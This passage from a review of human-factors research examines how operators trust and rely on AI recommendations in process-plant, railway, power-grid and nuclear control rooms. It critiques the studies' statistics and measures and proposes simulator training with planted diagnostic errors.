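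Real classifiers of this kind match new alarms with past alarm floods, so they are most likely to fail when a fault is new or closely resembles another. Operators often find those faults hardest too. But Ung's tool misdiagnosed a fault whose first alarm pointed to the cause, which a real classifier with that fault in its records might well have recognised. Researchers could make the script more realistic by running a real algorithm on simulated faults beforehand and using its mistakes and confidence figures.

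Ung also lists limits unrelated to the script. The participants were students, and COVID-19 restrictions made it harder to recruit more. They worked alone in a laboratory, with no other tasks. A colleague might have pointed out the low-flow alarm, but might also have repeated the tool's diagnosis with more confidence than the tool displayed.

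## A formaldehyde plant simulator with and without AI recommendations

All the students in Ung's experiment with wrong diagnoses had an AI tool, so it is hard to tell how they would have done without it. In a larger experiment at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, only some participants had AI recommendations. The recommendations clearly made people faster on two of three faults. The experiment is much less informative about trust, because the people without the AI had no recommendations to trust or distrust.

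### One experiment in several papers

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the whole experiment. Ninety-two people ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The researchers divided them into four equal groups, each with more support than the last:

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI recommendations |
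|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) also collects observations of the same 92 people. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2023) and *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) both compare 23 people without the AI to 25 with it. An earlier version of the latter appeared as *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024).

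Both comparisons almost certainly use groups 3 and 4, because everyone in them had on-screen procedures and Mietkiewicz and colleagues sometimes call their two groups "G3" and "G4". The two papers' reports that the AI group was faster therefore count as one finding.

The number of participants differs between the papers. Groups of 23 and 25 add up to 48, but Mietkiewicz and colleagues give a total of 50 and Abbas and colleagues give 47. If 92 people were split into four equal groups, each would have 23 members, so none could have 25. These discrepancies are probably too small to affect the main results.

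Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and their average age was 25. The two groups that Abbas and colleagues compared rated their familiarity with the process industry at 3 out of 5 on average, and with control rooms at 2.

Amazu and colleagues randomised sessions by time of day, but it is unclear whether they also assigned participants to groups at random. The groups' similar familiarity ratings are reassuring, but the background questions did not cover propensity to trust, so the groups may have differed in their attitudes to AI.

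### How the AI reached its recommendations

After about an hour of training, everyone handled three faults in the same order, with 15 to 18 minutes for each:

- *Pressure controller failure.* The nitrogen supply to the methanol tank fails while a pump keeps drawing methanol out, so the pressure falls. The operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
- *Nitrogen source failure.* The operator has to switch to a backup, which takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime.
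- *Temperature controller failure.* Adjusting the cooling water by hand does not work. The operator has to call a supervisor, who sends someone to the equipment, and keep the reactor from overheating until the repair.

The AI combined two kinds of software. The first was a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities that links readings, faults, actions and consequences. Mietkiewicz and colleagues built it largely from the plant's physical equations, and it looked ten minutes ahead in steps of one minute. To detect a fault, it checked whether the evidence was contradictory:

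$$\text{conflict}=\log\frac{P(e_1)\,P(e_2)\cdots P(e_n)}{P(e_1,e_2,\ldots,e_n)}$$

Here each $e$ is a reading or a setting. A positive value means that the combination occurs less often than it would if the readings and settings were unrelated. Suppose the nitrogen control is in automatic mode 90 per cent of the time and the flow is low 5 per cent of the time, but the two occur together only 0.5 per cent of the time. The ratio is 0.045 / 0.005 = 9, and its natural logarithm is 2.2, which signals a conflict.

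The software then adds a possible fault to the evidence. Suppose the controller is faulty 0.5 per cent of the time, and all three conditions occur together 0.45 per cent of the time. The ratio drops to 0.05 and its logarithm to −3.0. The fault explains the conflict, so the AI reports it as the cause.

The AI uses the diagram to choose an action, weighting the cost of each outcome by its probability. The diagram sets the cost of a tank explosion at about one million dollars. If one setting left a 2 per cent chance of an explosion and another left 0.1 per cent, their expected costs would be $20,000 and $1,000, and the AI would recommend the second setting. For the first fault, it recommended a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour.

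The second kind of software was a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error. It narrowed this range to a single value, 5.6. As a safeguard, the system displayed the agent's value only if it fell inside the diagram's range.

Participants in group 4 saw a suggestion box with the fault, its possible consequences and a short list of actions. The box sometimes appeared before the first alarm. Participants could press a button to acknowledge a suggestion. The full procedures were on the same screen, and many people used those instead. Comparing group 4 with group 3 therefore measures the effect of having the AI available, which may be smaller than the effect of following it.

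For the second fault, the AI first blamed the control valve and corrected itself about ten seconds later. The researchers treated the rest of its advice as optimal, so this experiment, unlike Ung's, cannot show how people respond to lasting errors.

### What the researchers measured

| | Measure | Groups it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | One question after all three scenarios: "How high is your trust in the decisions suggested by the recommendation system?" | AI group only |
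| Other opinions of the AI | Ratings of its explanations, its helpfulness, the extra work it caused, the need to check it, and whether the exact values increased trust | AI group only |
| Use of recommendations | Number of suggestions acknowledged; gap between a person's settings and the AI's values | AI group only |
| Workload | NASA Task Load Index, with six ratings such as mental demand and frustration | All |
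| Situation awareness | SART, a self-rating questionnaire after each scenario; SPAM, three spoken questions during it | All |
| Speed | Time to the first control action (reaction time), to the last relevant one (response time) and to recovery | All |
| Physiology | Heart rate, skin conductance, temperature, pupil size and eye movements | All |

The number of acknowledged suggestions is a poor measure of reliance, because people could follow a suggestion without acknowledging it. Amazu and colleagues report in *Lessons Learnt* that people often forgot to press the acknowledgement button, and that it was not available from the start.

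### Faster work and less awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared the speed of two groups of 21 people, one with AI recommendations and one without. The AI group had significantly shorter reaction and response times for the first two faults, but not for the third. An early warning may explain part of the advantage. Because suggestions came early, researchers could ask the AI group their first question about the situation as early as the second minute, while they asked many people in the other group at around the sixth.

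The AI group also had better "overall performance", but this mostly repeats the result for speed, because the researchers based the rating on recovery time and called the fastest quarter "optimal". Abbas and colleagues report that consequences such as a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor were nearly the same in both groups.

The evidence for lower workload is weak. The total workload score did not differ significantly between the groups. Of its six parts, only frustration differed significantly, and it was lower with the AI. With six independent tests, there is a 26 per cent chance of at least one false positive.

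Heart rate was also lower in the AI group, but two tests gave p = 0.05 and p = 0.09. Only 17 people with the AI and 14 without had usable data. Abbas and colleagues describe skin conductance, which usually rises with stress, as higher in the AI group, but Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference.

The papers' claims about situation awareness also conflict. Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract and conclusion that the AI increased it, but describe a decrease in their results and discussion. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference on SART, the self-rating questionnaire, and significantly lower scores on SPAM, the spoken questions.

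The first two SPAM questions did not allow a fair comparison because they differed between the groups. People without the AI had to say which alarm needed checking first, why an alarm was active and what they planned to do. The AI group had to say what the AI was suggesting and whether it was clear. Both groups got the same third question, about what would change in the plant after their action and why. The AI group scored significantly lower on that question too, so the loss of awareness is probably real.

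People following a full procedure have to troubleshoot before acting, while those using the AI's short list can act right away. That could explain the faster responses and the poorer understanding. However, the researchers scored the answers themselves and would have known which participants had the AI, which may have influenced the scores. The results point to a trade-off between speed and awareness more than one between workload and awareness.

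### Asking people about a tool they never used

Abbas and colleagues do not explicitly say who answered the trust question, but it was almost certainly only the AI group, since the other group saw no recommendations. The other group therefore has no trust score, so the study cannot test whether trust differed between the groups.

Asking everyone the question would not have solved this, because people without the AI would have had to imagine a tool or answer about AI in general, which is closer to measuring propensity to trust. Suppose the AI group had averaged 3.8 out of 5 and the other group 3.2. The difference could have arisen because using the tool increased people's trust, or because the real tool was better than the one the others imagined.

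The experiment contains an example of this problem. All four groups rated how helpful the support was for telling alarm priorities apart, although group 1's alarms were all white. Its members answered anyway:

| Mean rating (standard deviation) | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fault | 2.81 (1.54) | 4.38 (0.74) | 4.27 (0.83) | 4.43 (0.60) |
| Second fault | 2.67 (1.35) | 4.33 (0.73) | 4.40 (0.75) | 4.18 (0.94) |
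| Third fault | 2.19 (1.50) | 4.14 (1.15) | 3.68 (1.36) | 3.62 (1.16) |

Amazu and colleagues found that group 1's ratings were significantly lower for all three faults. But a rating of 2.81 for support that did not exist is hard to interpret. One person might answer 1 because there was no support, another 3 because they had no opinion, and another 4 because they could work out the priorities from the alarm list. After the first fault, ratings varied about twice as much in group 1 as in group 2, which fits this explanation.

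This does little harm for the alarm colours, since the researchers mainly wanted to know whether people noticed that the colours were missing. It would be a serious problem when measuring trust, because an imagined tool could be better or worse than the real one.

Answers are easier to compare when both groups used the thing they were asked about. Groups 3 and 4 both had on-screen procedures and rated them about equally helpful, at 4.23 and 4.26 after the first fault. The researchers could also have asked both groups how much they trusted the procedures, to find out whether AI suggestions on the same screen made people doubt the procedures.

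### Trust and reaction time within the AI group

The trust ratings can still show whether people who trusted the AI more also behaved differently. Abbas and colleagues report that higher trust correlated with shorter reaction times, lower pulse rates, lower skin conductance and smaller eye movements, though they displayed only correlations stronger than 0.4. They suggest that people who trusted the AI were more relaxed.

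They assessed significance with a two-sample t-test, which is the wrong test for a correlation. It compares two averages and cannot show whether two measures rise and fall together. The usual test for a correlation $r$ among $n$ people is

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

A correlation of −0.4 among 25 people gives $t$ = −2.09 and p = 0.047, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.69 to −0.01. Abbas and colleagues used a stricter significance threshold of 0.0019 because they tested many relationships. With 25 people, a correlation would have to be at least 0.59 in either direction to meet it. The results for pulse rate and skin conductance are probably even less certain. If they include only the 17 people with usable data, a correlation of 0.4 would not be significant even at the ordinary threshold of 0.05.

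The researchers also calculated the correlations for "both groups combined", although only the AI group had trust ratings. If their software skipped everyone without a rating, the results describe the AI group alone. If it counted missing ratings as zeros, it could have produced a correlation between trust and reaction time that did not exist within the AI group.

Suppose the AI group averaged 4 for trust and 60 seconds for reaction time, while the other 23 people had zeros for trust and averaged 100 seconds. If the standard deviations were 0.8 points for the AI group's real trust ratings and 30 seconds for reaction times in both groups, the correlation across all 48 people would be about −0.53, even if trust and speed were unrelated within the AI group.

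The result for skin conductance suggests that this did not happen. Skin conductance was higher in the AI group, so trust scores of zero for the other group would have pushed the correlation between skin conductance and trust upwards, but the reported correlation was negative.

Even a sound correlation would not show whether trust or quick action came first. People may act quickly because they trust the AI, or they may come to trust it because they noticed a suggestion early, followed it and saw the pressure recover. Observations in *Lessons Learnt* make the second explanation plausible. Some participants did not notice the suggestions immediately. Others tried to follow both the AI and the full procedures, thought the two conflicted, lost trust in the AI and stopped using it. These participants could have been slow and given low ratings because of what happened during the task.

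Experience could also affect both trust and speed. People who were more familiar with control rooms tended to use the suggestions more and find them more helpful. Asking about trust after each fault would have helped separate these explanations. The researchers could then have tested whether trust after the first fault predicted reaction time on the second among people who had reacted equally fast to the first.

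Reaction time is also an indirect measure of reliance, because a confident operator can act quickly without the AI. The gap between people's settings and the values the AI recommended is a more direct measure. People with smaller gaps rated the AI's help and support more highly. Abbas and colleagues also write that larger gaps reduced trust in the AI, but they don't list trust among the measures that correlated with the gap, so the strength of this link is unclear.

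One participant, P30, preferred the full procedures, did not follow the AI and failed to bring the plant under control. P30 nevertheless gave the AI a higher trust rating than P32, who followed it and recovered faster. Abbas and colleagues suggest that P30 decided afterwards that following the AI would have worked better. If so, the rating is a poor measure of how much P30 trusted the AI while ignoring it.

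### Comparisons that could test trust

To compare trust in the AI between groups, the researchers would have needed to give both groups an AI. They could have made a second version by changing one part of their system:

| Second version of the AI | What a difference in trust would show |
|---|---|
| Gives the wrong cause for one of the three faults | The effect of accuracy |
| Lists actions without the fault and its consequences | The effect of the explanation |
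| Gives a range, such as 4 to 7, instead of 5.6 | The effect of exact values |

The researchers asked participants whether the exact values had increased their trust. Participants would have had to guess, because they had not used the same AI without those values. With the third version in the table, each of the two groups would rate the AI it had used, and the researchers would compare the averages.

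With about 24 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences in trust of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The difference between Parmar and Thomas's baseline and moderately accurate weather tools was smaller. Two groups of 46, each using a different version of the AI, would have been large enough to detect a difference of that size. The Turin researchers had the 92 people for this, but they would have had to give up the comparisons of alarm colours and procedures. To measure the AI's effects on speed and awareness, they would also have needed more people for a group without it, though that group could have skipped the trust questions.

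## Studies with professional operators

Parts of Britain's railway have for decades used automation to make decisions that signallers can overrule. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) compared how much experienced signallers intervened with how much they said they trusted the system. All 21 signallers had used the same automation for at least five years and were controlling real trains, whereas the students in the chemical plant experiments had only just started using their AI tools.

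### Signallers and automatic route setting

Automated Route Setting (ARS) reads the timetable, sets a route for each train and decides which goes first when trains are late. Signallers can switch it off entirely or for one stretch of track, or set a route by hand before ARS does. They rarely switch it off but often intervene. ARS does not display which route it will set next, so signallers have to anticipate its choices from experience.

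Balfe and colleagues chose eight workstations in four signalling centres and observed each workstation three times. The observations always ran from 4:30 to 6 p.m., so the traffic at a given workstation was nearly the same each time. Every five seconds, the observer noted which of five activities the signaller was doing. A sixth code covered level-crossing cameras at one centre. In a test of the method, two observers agreed 80 per cent of the time.

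| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the screens | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Quiet time, such as chatting or making tea | 22% | 4% | 66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3% | 23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Communicating about the trains | 8% | 0.4% | 21% |

Interventions took up about eight of the 90 minutes. Most lasted around eight seconds, so a typical signaller intervened perhaps 60 times. Balfe and colleagues did not judge whether each intervention was right, so their figures do not show whether a signaller was preventing delays or overruling good decisions.

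Signallers at the same workstation spent their time very differently. But the researchers happened to observe one man at the same workstation on two trouble-free days, and he intervened far more on one day than on the other. A single 90-minute observation is therefore an imprecise measure of how someone usually works.

After the observation, the signallers rated 19 statements on a five-point scale. Their answers to "I trust ARS" were neutral on average, though three strongly disagreed. They all agreed that ARS performs well in normal running, but strongly disagreed that it does so during disruption, and most thought it less competent than themselves. The neutral average does not show that these signallers had learned when to trust the system.

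### Who intervened, and what they thought of the system

To compare trust with behaviour, Balfe and colleagues sorted 19 of the signallers into low, medium and high groups for monitoring, intervention and quiet time. They ranked each signaller against others at the same workstation to allow for differences in traffic. The low-intervention group had eight signallers and the high-intervention group had five. The table lists every statement on which a low and a high group differed significantly, which required a *t* of about 2.2.

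| Statement (in brief) | Who agreed more | *t* |
|---|---|---|
| I understand how ARS works | Low intervention | 2.85 |
| I understand why it makes its decisions | Low intervention | 2.78 |
| I trust ARS | Low intervention | 2.48 |
| I can rely on it to function as it should | Low intervention | 2.43 |
| It gives explicit information on its intended actions | Low intervention | 2.39 |
| I feel certain it will cope, even without a reason to | Low intervention | 2.37 |
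| It is very unpredictable | High intervention | 2.34 |
| When I am unsure about its decision, I am confident it is right | High quiet time | 2.76 |
| It is easy to understand what it does | High quiet time | 2.18 |

The results are all in the same direction, but they are weaker evidence than the length of the table suggests. The 19 statements and three activities gave 57 comparisons, of which about three would be significant by chance alone. Balfe and colleagues do not mention correcting for this, and a strict correction would leave none of the nine significant, since the smallest p-value is about 0.016. The statements also overlap, because someone who dislikes ARS will probably mark it down on most of them. One signaller chose to work without ARS, and he was probably among the five in the high-intervention group, where a single person can shift the average a lot.

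The result for feedback is particularly odd because the groups disagreed about whether ARS gives explicit information on its intended actions, even though they all had the same system and it gives no indication of the route it will set. Their answers may reflect how well they could predict what it would do next, or just how much they liked it.

Trust did not differ between signallers who monitored a lot and those who monitored little, whereas operators in the pasteuriser experiments watched automation less when they trusted it more. This may be partly because monitoring covered very different behaviour. The signallers were sitting back for more than half of their monitoring time, and the observer could not tell how much attention they were paying.

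Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding, rather than reliability or competence, mainly separated signallers who intervened little from those who intervened a lot. They suggest that trust in real-world automation may be fundamentally different from trust in the laboratory. The data don't support going that far, because everyone agreed about how well ARS performs in normal running, so statements about that could not separate the two groups. Performance could matter most when researchers vary how well the automation works and measure how trust changes, as in the pasteuriser studies, and understanding could matter most when they ask why people differ about one system, as Balfe and colleagues did.

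It is also unclear whether trust affected how often the signallers intervened. The researchers grouped the signallers by what they did, so the groups may have differed in many other ways. Low trust could make a signaller intervene, but a signaller who keeps intervening also has fewer chances to learn how ARS works. Some signallers may be more confident in their own decisions, or like to be in control. Understanding ARS could also reduce interventions without any change in trust, because a signaller who knows that ARS will hold the late train doesn't need to do it himself. And because the questionnaire came last, a signaller who had just spent 90 minutes overruling ARS may have given answers consistent with that behaviour.

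A better test would teach a randomly chosen half of the signallers how ARS makes its decisions, then observe everyone again over several days. If the trained signallers intervened less than the others, understanding would be a cause of the difference. Measuring trust as well would show whether it changed along with their behaviour.

### One expert and a power-grid tool

Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested a recommendation tool with one expert in a replica of a power-grid control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. A real control room has several operators with different roles, but the researchers used one participant because COVID restrictions limited numbers and they wanted to focus on how one person dealt with the tool.

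The task was contingency analysis, in which grid operators check what would happen if they lost any single line, transformer or other piece of equipment. If the loss would overload other equipment or make voltages collapse, they trace the cause and change something in advance. The operating manual in the experiment allowed 15 minutes for the most serious cases.

The tool, an early prototype called ACAT, used a neural network to recommend actions such as shifting generation or shedding load (cutting off some customers). The participant faced seven simulated scenarios, each with and without ACAT, and never saw the same one twice in a day. He could ignore the recommendations and could test a solution on a copy of the grid before applying it to the simulated live system.

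| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Each change to equipment, with the time | Speed, how much he altered the grid, and whether equipment stayed within its limits |
| Heart rate variability and the NASA Task Load Index | Workload |
| A version of Madsen and Gregor's trust questionnaire after each trial | Trust in ACAT or, in trials without it, in the written procedures |
| Spontaneous comments and interviews | His reasons for accepting or rejecting recommendations |

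Asking about the procedures was a good way to avoid a problem in the Turin experiment, where people without the AI had nothing to rate. In this study, the participant rated the aid he had just used. He was new to both these procedures and ACAT, so he was not comparing the tool with something he had relied on for years.

In five of the seven scenarios, he trusted ACAT less than the procedures on every dimension. His average ratings in those scenarios ranged from 1.73 to 2.29 out of 5 for ACAT and from 3.00 to 3.33 for the procedures. In the first scenario, however, he rated the two about equally for reliability, competence and understandability. His ratings of ACAT on these dimensions dropped quickly and then stayed low, so a single questionnaire at the end would not have shown the drop.

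The interviews explain much of his distrust. ACAT identified places on the grid by number, while operators know them by name, so he had to translate each recommendation. It often recommended shedding load, which operators treat as a last resort, and he solved every scenario without doing so. He avoided using ACAT in many scenarios, and he also said he had not used it enough to know how reliable it was.

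Wenskovitch and colleagues call this disuse, a term that fits only if ACAT would have helped, and the evidence on that is mixed. With ACAT available, the operator was slower in four scenarios and faster in three, including one that he solved from memory. He also made larger changes to the grid in four of the seven. He made smaller changes in two others, and the researchers conclude that the tool helped him although he did not trust it. Practice may explain the improvement in one of those two, which he had already solved without ACAT, but it is an unlikely explanation for the other, where the trial with ACAT came first.

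Wenskovitch and colleagues could have used the log of his actions to count how many recommendations he carried out, but they do not report this number. Without it, it is hard to tell how much ACAT contributed to the good or bad results.

A single participant can provide statistical evidence about himself. Suppose researchers toss a coin for each scenario to decide whether he first faces it with or without the tool. If the tool makes no difference, the chance that he will be slower with it in all seven is

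$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7=\tfrac{1}{128}\approx 0.008$$

A slowdown in four out of seven is about what chance would produce, and even seven out of seven would not show how the next operator would react. The study was much more useful for finding faults in the tool, because one expert is enough to discover that operators do not use its numbers.

### Nuclear plants

There is even less evidence for nuclear plants. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature and describes experiments in progress, but has no data from operators. The researchers, from Idaho National Laboratory and Old Dominion University, propose adding a chatbot based on a large language model to VIPER, an interface that displays diagnoses of equipment health for planning maintenance. Staff could then ask questions about a diagnosis in ordinary language.

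Such a chatbot may give false answers. Yamani and colleagues point out that users who miss an error may draw the wrong conclusion, while those who notice it may trust the system less in future. A high trust score could therefore mean that the chatbot made few errors or that nobody noticed them. To distinguish between these, researchers would need to plant errors and record who noticed them.

The review covers 41 papers: 21 on trustworthiness, nine on the system's performance, six on perceived risk and only five on operator skill. When the review came out in June 2025, the team was running experiments on whether colour-coding the chatbot's confidence affects people's behaviour, trust and eye movements. The team was also extending this work to compare university students with laboratory employees, who may know more about nuclear power but are not necessarily licensed operators.

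Argonne National Laboratory has combined a language model with PRO-AID, a diagnostic tool that compares live plant data with expected behaviour. According to AIwire (2024), the researchers warned that the language model needs constraints to stop it from giving misleading information. This precaution is sensible but isn't evidence of how operators would respond.

A limited search for simulator studies from 2025 or 2026 in which licensed nuclear operators used AI diagnoses found none, although some may exist.

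### How often studies involve professionals

For *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) searched four databases for studies in which the intended users of an AI system tried or evaluated it. Only 24 of 640 articles met their criteria. Seventeen of those were about healthcare, and no other industry had more than three. The studies had between four and 129 participants, with an average of about 27.

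Bach and colleagues reviewed only studies with intended users, and they say that many articles failed this criterion. Most participants in the studies they reviewed were experts in their own field, though not in AI. This does not contradict Raees and Papangelis's finding that 20 of 22 experiments on AI advice used novices, because Bach and colleagues' review describes studies with professionals and cannot show what share of all studies use them.

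Sixteen of the 24 studies in the review used only subjective measures, such as questionnaires and interviews. Seven combined these with objective measures, and one measured only eye movements. The figure of 16 includes interviews and could include questions that researchers wrote for a single study, so it is not a count of validated questionnaires. Most of the 24 studies therefore had no behavioural record to compare with what the experts said.

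One of the 24 studies illustrates why the choice of participants matters. Researchers developed a robot to help people with Parkinson's disease sort their medication. Students, who had no sorting routine of their own, mostly liked it, but patients found it confusing, partly because it sorted the pills differently from the way they did.

### What changes with experts

Professional operators can often compare an AI's answer with their own, which Ung's students were much less able to do. The power-grid expert, for example, could see that ACAT was shedding load too readily. Professionals may therefore follow fewer wrong diagnoses than students do. But experience can also mislead them, because a wrong diagnosis may be harder to doubt when it resembles a fault they have seen many times.

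Professionals also have to answer for their decisions. In Bach and colleagues' review, medical practitioners said that official approval and legal liability affected whether they would use an AI system. An operator might likewise trust a diagnosis but follow the written procedure because it is easier to defend after an accident. Yamani and colleagues cite studies in which greater risk made people rely more on automation, and others in which it made them use it less. A simulator cannot reproduce the danger, but researchers can reproduce some of the accountability by having operators explain their decisions to a supervisor afterwards.

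Individual reliance is harder to measure when operators work in a crew. Suppose one operator doubts a diagnosis, the shift supervisor accepts it, and a third person closes the valve. The log contains a single action, which appears to show that the whole crew relied on the tool. To find out what each person thought, researchers could have everyone privately note the cause they think most likely before the crew discusses it. If that would disrupt the work too much, researchers could ask immediately afterwards, although by then people may have adopted the supervisor's view.

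Long use of one system changes what a trust score means. After at least five years with ARS, the signallers had firm views about when it works and when it doesn't. Someone who has used a tool for an hour can give only a first impression, so laboratory experiments can show how trust begins but are a poor guide to the level it reaches after long use. Bach and colleagues note that research typically covers a short or one-off interaction. Length and frequency of use were not among the seven influences they identified in their 24 studies.

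### Repeated sessions with planted errors

Few professionals are available for any one study, so it makes sense to learn more from each of them. Researchers could add an AI diagnostic tool to operators' regular simulator training and have it give a few wrong diagnoses. Suppose 16 operators, working individually, each attend six sessions over a year and deal with eight faults per session. If the tool is wrong about six of the 48 faults, it is right 88 per cent of the time. That is much more realistic than Ung's script, which was wrong half the time.

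The 16 operators would respond to 96 wrong diagnoses in all. Responses from the same person tend to be similar, so these are worth fewer than 96 responses from different people. The formula for crews also applies here, with *m* as the number of wrong diagnoses per operator and $\rho$ as the similarity of one person's responses. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the effective number is

$$\frac{96}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{96}{1+5\times0.3}\approx 38$$

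If operators followed 40 per cent of the wrong diagnoses, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, compared with about 24 points if each operator saw only one wrong diagnosis. The estimate for any individual operator would still be rough, because it would depend on only six responses.

For each fault, some operators should be shown the right diagnosis, some a wrong one and some none. Operators should also select the most likely cause on the screen when they act, and fill in the three-item trust scale before anyone tells them the true cause.

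The errors should come at irregular intervals. An operator who notices that exactly one diagnosis in each session is wrong will start looking for it, so some sessions should have no errors and others should have two. If researchers randomize when each operator meets an error, they can compare operators who have just learned of one with those who have not yet met one. This would show how much a mistake reduces trust and later reliance, and how long the effect lasts.

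Instructors would have to correct every wrong diagnosis before the operators went back on shift, since applying a false lesson from the simulator could be dangerous in the plant. The operators would then know that the tool's errors might be deliberate, and could become more suspicious in training than they are at work. Researchers can check for this by comparing how often operators in the simulator and in the control room open the relevant trend displays before accepting a diagnosis.
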